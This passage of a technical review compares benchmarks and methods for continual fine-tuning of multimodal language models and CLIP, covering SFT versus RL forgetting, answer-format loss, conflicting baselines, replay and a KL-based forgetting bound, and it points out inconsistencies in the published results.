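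The choice of examples doesn't always explain the whole difference between SFT and RL. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. When the researchers instead trained all the parameters of the smaller model, its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 35.0% after ordinary SFT, 45.0% after SFT on medium-difficulty examples and 50.6% after RL. The choice of examples therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gap for the smaller model, and it accounted for the whole gap for the larger one.

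The card game could help distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could train a model with SFT on only the medium-difficulty hands, then test it with different card values. If the model did as well as after RL, the choice of examples would be enough to explain RL's advantage. If it still counted kings as 10, learning from its own scored answers would probably matter as well.

A second experiment could keep the questions fixed and vary only whose answers the model imitates. Lu and colleagues have some evidence on this from maths and science questions. SFT on the model's own correct answers averaged 53.2%, almost the same as RL (53.1%), while SFT on a larger model's answers to the medium-difficulty questions reached 55.3%. The source of the answers seems to matter there too, although the differences are small.

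### Sequences of updates for contrastive models

Early tests of repeated updates to CLIP differed mainly in how they divided the data. The MTIL test (2023) trains the model on 11 recognition datasets, one after another, while TiC-CLIP (2023) orders image–text pairs by date. TiC-CLIP found that continuing to train the latest model while replaying old data took much less computation than retraining from scratch. FoMo-in-Flux (2024) limits the computation for each update, so methods that need more computation per step get fewer steps.

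These tests differ too much in methods, data and budgets to show whether methods rank the same when the data is ordered by task as when it is ordered by date. A direct comparison would take one dated collection, split it once by topic and once by month, and run the same methods on both splits. The rankings could well differ, because stages split by date overlap much more than stages split by task.

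Most of these tests focus on classification, but people also use contrastive models to find the image that matches a text. Yu and colleagues warn that the image and text features of the same example tend to drift apart during continual learning, which could harm such searches. *Beyond Classification* (2026) tests them on seven datasets, from Flickr photos to art and medical images, each split into two consecutive stages. The score is the share of texts for which the right image ranks first, averaged over all 14 stages.

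| Training of CLIP | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.4% |
| EWC | 42.2% |
| Mod-X | 43.2% |
| C-CLIP | 41.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning ended with a higher average score across all 14 parts than the original model, and about the same as the three special methods. Results on individual parts differed more. EWC scored 15% on the medical images, compared with 9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on Flickr photos.

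This sequence keeps the two halves of each dataset together, which may limit forgetting. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) instead alternates between classification and image–text search over 16 datasets. It uses the same order for every method and random seed, so repeated runs don't measure how much the results depend on that order.

### Lost answer formats and lost knowledge

An MLLM can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. If the expected answer is "Two" and the model writes "Two apples", a strict test counts an error. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CoIN*, checked how much apparent forgetting comes from such changes in format. They trained three MLLMs on eight tasks in turn, using LoRA and no stored examples, and scored every answer in two ways. The strict score compares the answer with the expected one. For the content score, the language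 model Qwen-1.5-32B grades the key information, regardless of form. The table shows LLaVA's results on four of the tasks.

| Task | Strict, after its own stage | Strict, at the end | Content, after its own stage | Content, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science questions | 82% | 21% | 92 | 82 |
| Naming the object in a photo (ImageNet) | 96% | 10% | 97 | 55 |
| Questions from blind people about their photos | 55% | 32% | 42 | 47 |
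| Drawing a box around an object | 31% | 1% | 58 | 52 |

Averaged over all eight tasks, the strict score fell by 32.6 points and the content score by 10.9. Qwen-VL's scores fell by 16.9 and 3.3 points. The third model, MiniGPT-v2, improved by 6.0 points on the strict score and stayed level on content. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lose the ability to follow instructions about how to answer and keep most of their knowledge.

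That fits the science questions well but ImageNet less well, because the content score on ImageNet also fell by 42 points. The content score also has problems. MiniGPT-v2 got 0% of the boxes right by the strict score throughout, yet the grader gave its boxes 91 to 94 out of 100. The grader is a language model that never sees the photo, so it can hardly tell whether a box is in the right place. The researchers compared the grader with GPT-4 and with people and found similar overall trends, but for boxes it would be better to measure the overlap with the correct box.

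Stage-by-stage results can also point to lost formats. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports these results for UCIT, a sequence of six datasets. The first task is to name objects in ImageNet-R.

| Latest training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-R, plain LoRA |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 92.0% |
| Questions about scientific figures | 90.6% |
| Captions for blind people's photos | 74.0% |
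| Questions about icons and diagrams | 72.7% |
| Arithmetic about simple shapes | 69.0% |
| Captions for Flickr photos | 58.0% |

The two captioning stages account for 28 of the 34 points lost, possibly because a model just trained to write captions answers with a sentence where the test requires a single name. This is a guess from the pattern, but a tester could easily check it by adding one example of the required format to the prompt. If most of the accuracy came back, that would show the knowledge was still in the model.

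Whether lost formats count as errors depends on how the answers will be used. A person would understand "Two apples", but software that expects a number might fail. Publishing both scores lets readers choose the one that fits their use.

### Opposite conclusions from the same five domains

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-CL*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on satellite images, medical images, driving scenes, science questions and stock charts, in that order. After plain LoRA training on all five, the model averaged 28.5%, down from 34.9% before the training. Its score on driving scenes fell from 15.6% to 0.8%. Some of this decline may again come from the model failing to follow the answer format, because the researchers saw some updated models choose answer options that didn't exist.

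In *MCITlib*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the same model, domains and order, also without replay. Their plain LoRA model ended at 53.0%, and they concluded that forgetting in MLLMs is milder than in traditional tests. The two papers report identical accuracy for the original model on every domain, so the questions and scoring are probably the same. The 24.5-point difference most likely comes from the training settings. Guo and colleagues used small LoRA matrices of rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002, while Zhao and colleagues give 128 as their default rank.

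The difference is large enough to change the ranking of methods. A plain LoRA score of 53.0% would beat every rival method that Zhao and colleagues tested without replay, the best of which reached 50.6%. Testers should therefore tune the plain baseline as carefully as the new method before crediting the new method with an improvement.

The special methods had much smaller advantages when Guo and colleagues compared them using settings as similar as possible. On the five domains, all seven beat plain LoRA by 1 to 7 points. On UCIT, three of the seven ended below plain LoRA's 61.2%. One of these, ModalPrompt, lost almost nothing after each stage, but it had initially reached only 51% on ImageNet-R, compared with 92% for plain LoRA.

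Guo and colleagues name DISCO (unrelated to the evaluation paper of the same name) as the best method on both sequences. DISCO keeps a separate LoRA module for each task and chooses among them by comparing texts. However, it was the best only among methods trained for one to three passes over the data. Their table also includes a version of ModalPrompt trained for ten passes, which reached 61.8% on the five domains, compared with DISCO's 60.3%.

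### When replay is enough

Replay did little for plain LoRA in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although it helped several special methods a lot. The table shows final averages over the five domains.

| Method | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 28.5% | 29.8% |
| O-LoRA | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 43.9% | 55.7% |
| L2P | 50.6% | 55.0% |
| ModalPrompt | 50.4% | 48.4% |

(The 29.8% is the mean of the five published accuracies. The paper's own average for that row is 36.8%, which doesn't match them.)

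The TiC-CLIP result was much more favourable to plain training with replay. This may be because date-ordered data overlap from stage to stage, so even the new data help preserve old abilities. The amount of replay may also matter. Neither result shows how plain LoRA with replay would perform under Guo and colleagues' gentler settings, and that test would be a useful baseline for later papers.

Zhao and colleagues' method, MR-LoRA, trains a new LoRA module for each domain and leaves the older ones unchanged. The same MLLM, with one more module added, acts as a router that selects which domain's module to use for each question. The router needs only 20 stored examples per domain, without answers, and selects the right module about 96% of the time. MR-LoRA's final average was 67.3%.

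This works well partly because the domains are so different. The large distance between satellite images and stock charts, for example, makes the TV bound useless but also makes the two easy for the router to tell apart. If the stages were consecutive months of street photos, the router would have much smaller differences to work with.

A second sequence in the same paper adds a distribution shift at each stage by testing on datasets not used in training. The model learns to read text in images, solve maths problems, count objects and operate software, in that order. After training on 128,100 examples of text reading, plain LoRA scored 31.1% on the text-reading test, the same as the original model. After all four stages, its score on that test had fallen to 10.8%.

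For a user who needs all four abilities, most methods in this sequence were worse than leaving the model alone, and some were only slightly better. The original model averaged 35.7% across the four abilities, compared with 39.9% after MR-LoRA and 23.8% after plain LoRA. Adding replay to plain LoRA lowered the average slightly, to 20.5%.

### Reinforcement learning over several updates

Several studies report that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that some of this evidence comes from a single kind of puzzle, and some from datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have seen similar questions in pretraining. They built a new sequence of tasks, MRCL, from datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial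 charts. They chose tasks on which the original model did poorly and assigned low probability to the correct answers.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The middle column is learning accuracy.

| Training | After each task's own stage | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| RL: GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| RL: GRPO with a penalty on drift | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| RL: GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
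| RL: CPO, the new method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but the ordinary RL methods still lost 7 to 14 points. The comparison is imperfect because the paper lists two navigation scores for the original model, 3% next to the SFT results and 21% next to the RL results, so the two groups probably used different prompts.

Luo and colleagues explain the forgetting with an argument based on TV distance. Here the distance is between the old and new models' answers to the same old questions, and not between two datasets. As with any bounded loss, the average score can change by at most its range, B, times this distance. Pinsker's inequality then gives

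change in average score on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2),

where H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the KL divergence of the new model's next-token probabilities from the old model's, averaged over answers that the old model writes to old questions.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens. If D is 0.0001 nats, the score can change by at most √(200 × 0.0001 / 2) = 0.1, or 10 points. If D is 0.01 nats, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of scores. The bound is therefore useful for long chains of reasoning only if the changes per token are extremely small. Its advantage is that a developer who has kept the old questions can estimate it without knowing the correct answers.

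The usual RL penalty on drift compares the updated model with the original on the new task's questions, so it may not limit drift on old tasks. Luo and colleagues say this penalty impairs learning without reliably improving final accuracy. But in the table above, it raised final accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced learning by only 0.7 points, so the evidence for their claim must come from the other model sizes.

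After each task, the paper's own method, CPO, marks the parameters that changed most and penalises further changes to them. It stores no old questions. Marking the same number of parameters at random gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO without any protection, so the choice of parameters matters.

The researchers also ran 11 tests from outside the sequence. The original model averaged 59.5% on these, the SFT model 44.9% and the CPO model 64.3%. They describe CPO as consistently preserving the original abilities better than the other methods. But on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in real scenes, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.4% after CPO, below the SFT model's 51.2%. The CPO model's average still rose because its scores in mathematics and document reading improved.

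MRCL would also be well suited to testing Lu and colleagues' explanation, because its tasks are difficult for the original model and many of the examples are therefore probably hard in their sense. If SFT without those examples caused as little forgetting as RL, the choice of examples would explain part of the difference in forgetting between the two methods after several updates as well as after one.

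### Which results can be compared

You can't rank methods across these tests by their final averages, because the tests use different models, questions and training budgets. It is safer to compare each updated model with its own starting point, as the table does for plain supervised training without replay.

| Test | Base model | Stages | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA | 8 | 7.1% | 28.7% |
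| Zhao and colleagues, domains | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | 34.9% | 28.5% |
| Guo and colleagues, same domains | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | 34.9% | 53.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, UCIT | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6 | 31.7% | 61.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 | 34.7% | 40.3% |

In four of the five rows, the updated model scored higher on average than the original, despite the forgetting. But the original models often scored low because their answers didn't follow the expected format. For example, before any of the training, LLaVA scored 7.1%, even though its average content score was 65 out of 100.

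Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Chen and colleagues calculate backward transfer by dividing the total change by all eight tasks, although no later training can affect the last one. Guo and colleagues leave out the last task, and with their formula LLaVA's backward transfer would be −37.3 instead of −32.6.

Later papers also change the task sequences. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) treats each dataset in CoIN as its own stage, whereas Chen and colleagues grouped ten datasets into eight tasks. Its main experiments still use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, but it repeats some of them with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. These repeats are useful because a method that helps an older model may not help a newer one.

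A fair comparison also requires methods to have the same access to old data. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* puts methods that store or generate old examples in one group and methods that need to know the task in another, and compares neither group directly with methods that need neither old examples nor the task's identity. If a method generates old examples, the paper also reports how many.

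Some gains are too small to show reliably which method is better. *Progressive Multimodal Alignment for Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) adds a new component to existing methods and tests it on the same five domains. The component raised DISCO's final average to 62.6%, but the paper lists two results for DISCO without it, 60.3% and 59.2%. The component improved HiDe-LLaVA by 1.3 points, barely more than the 1.1-point difference between those two DISCO results.
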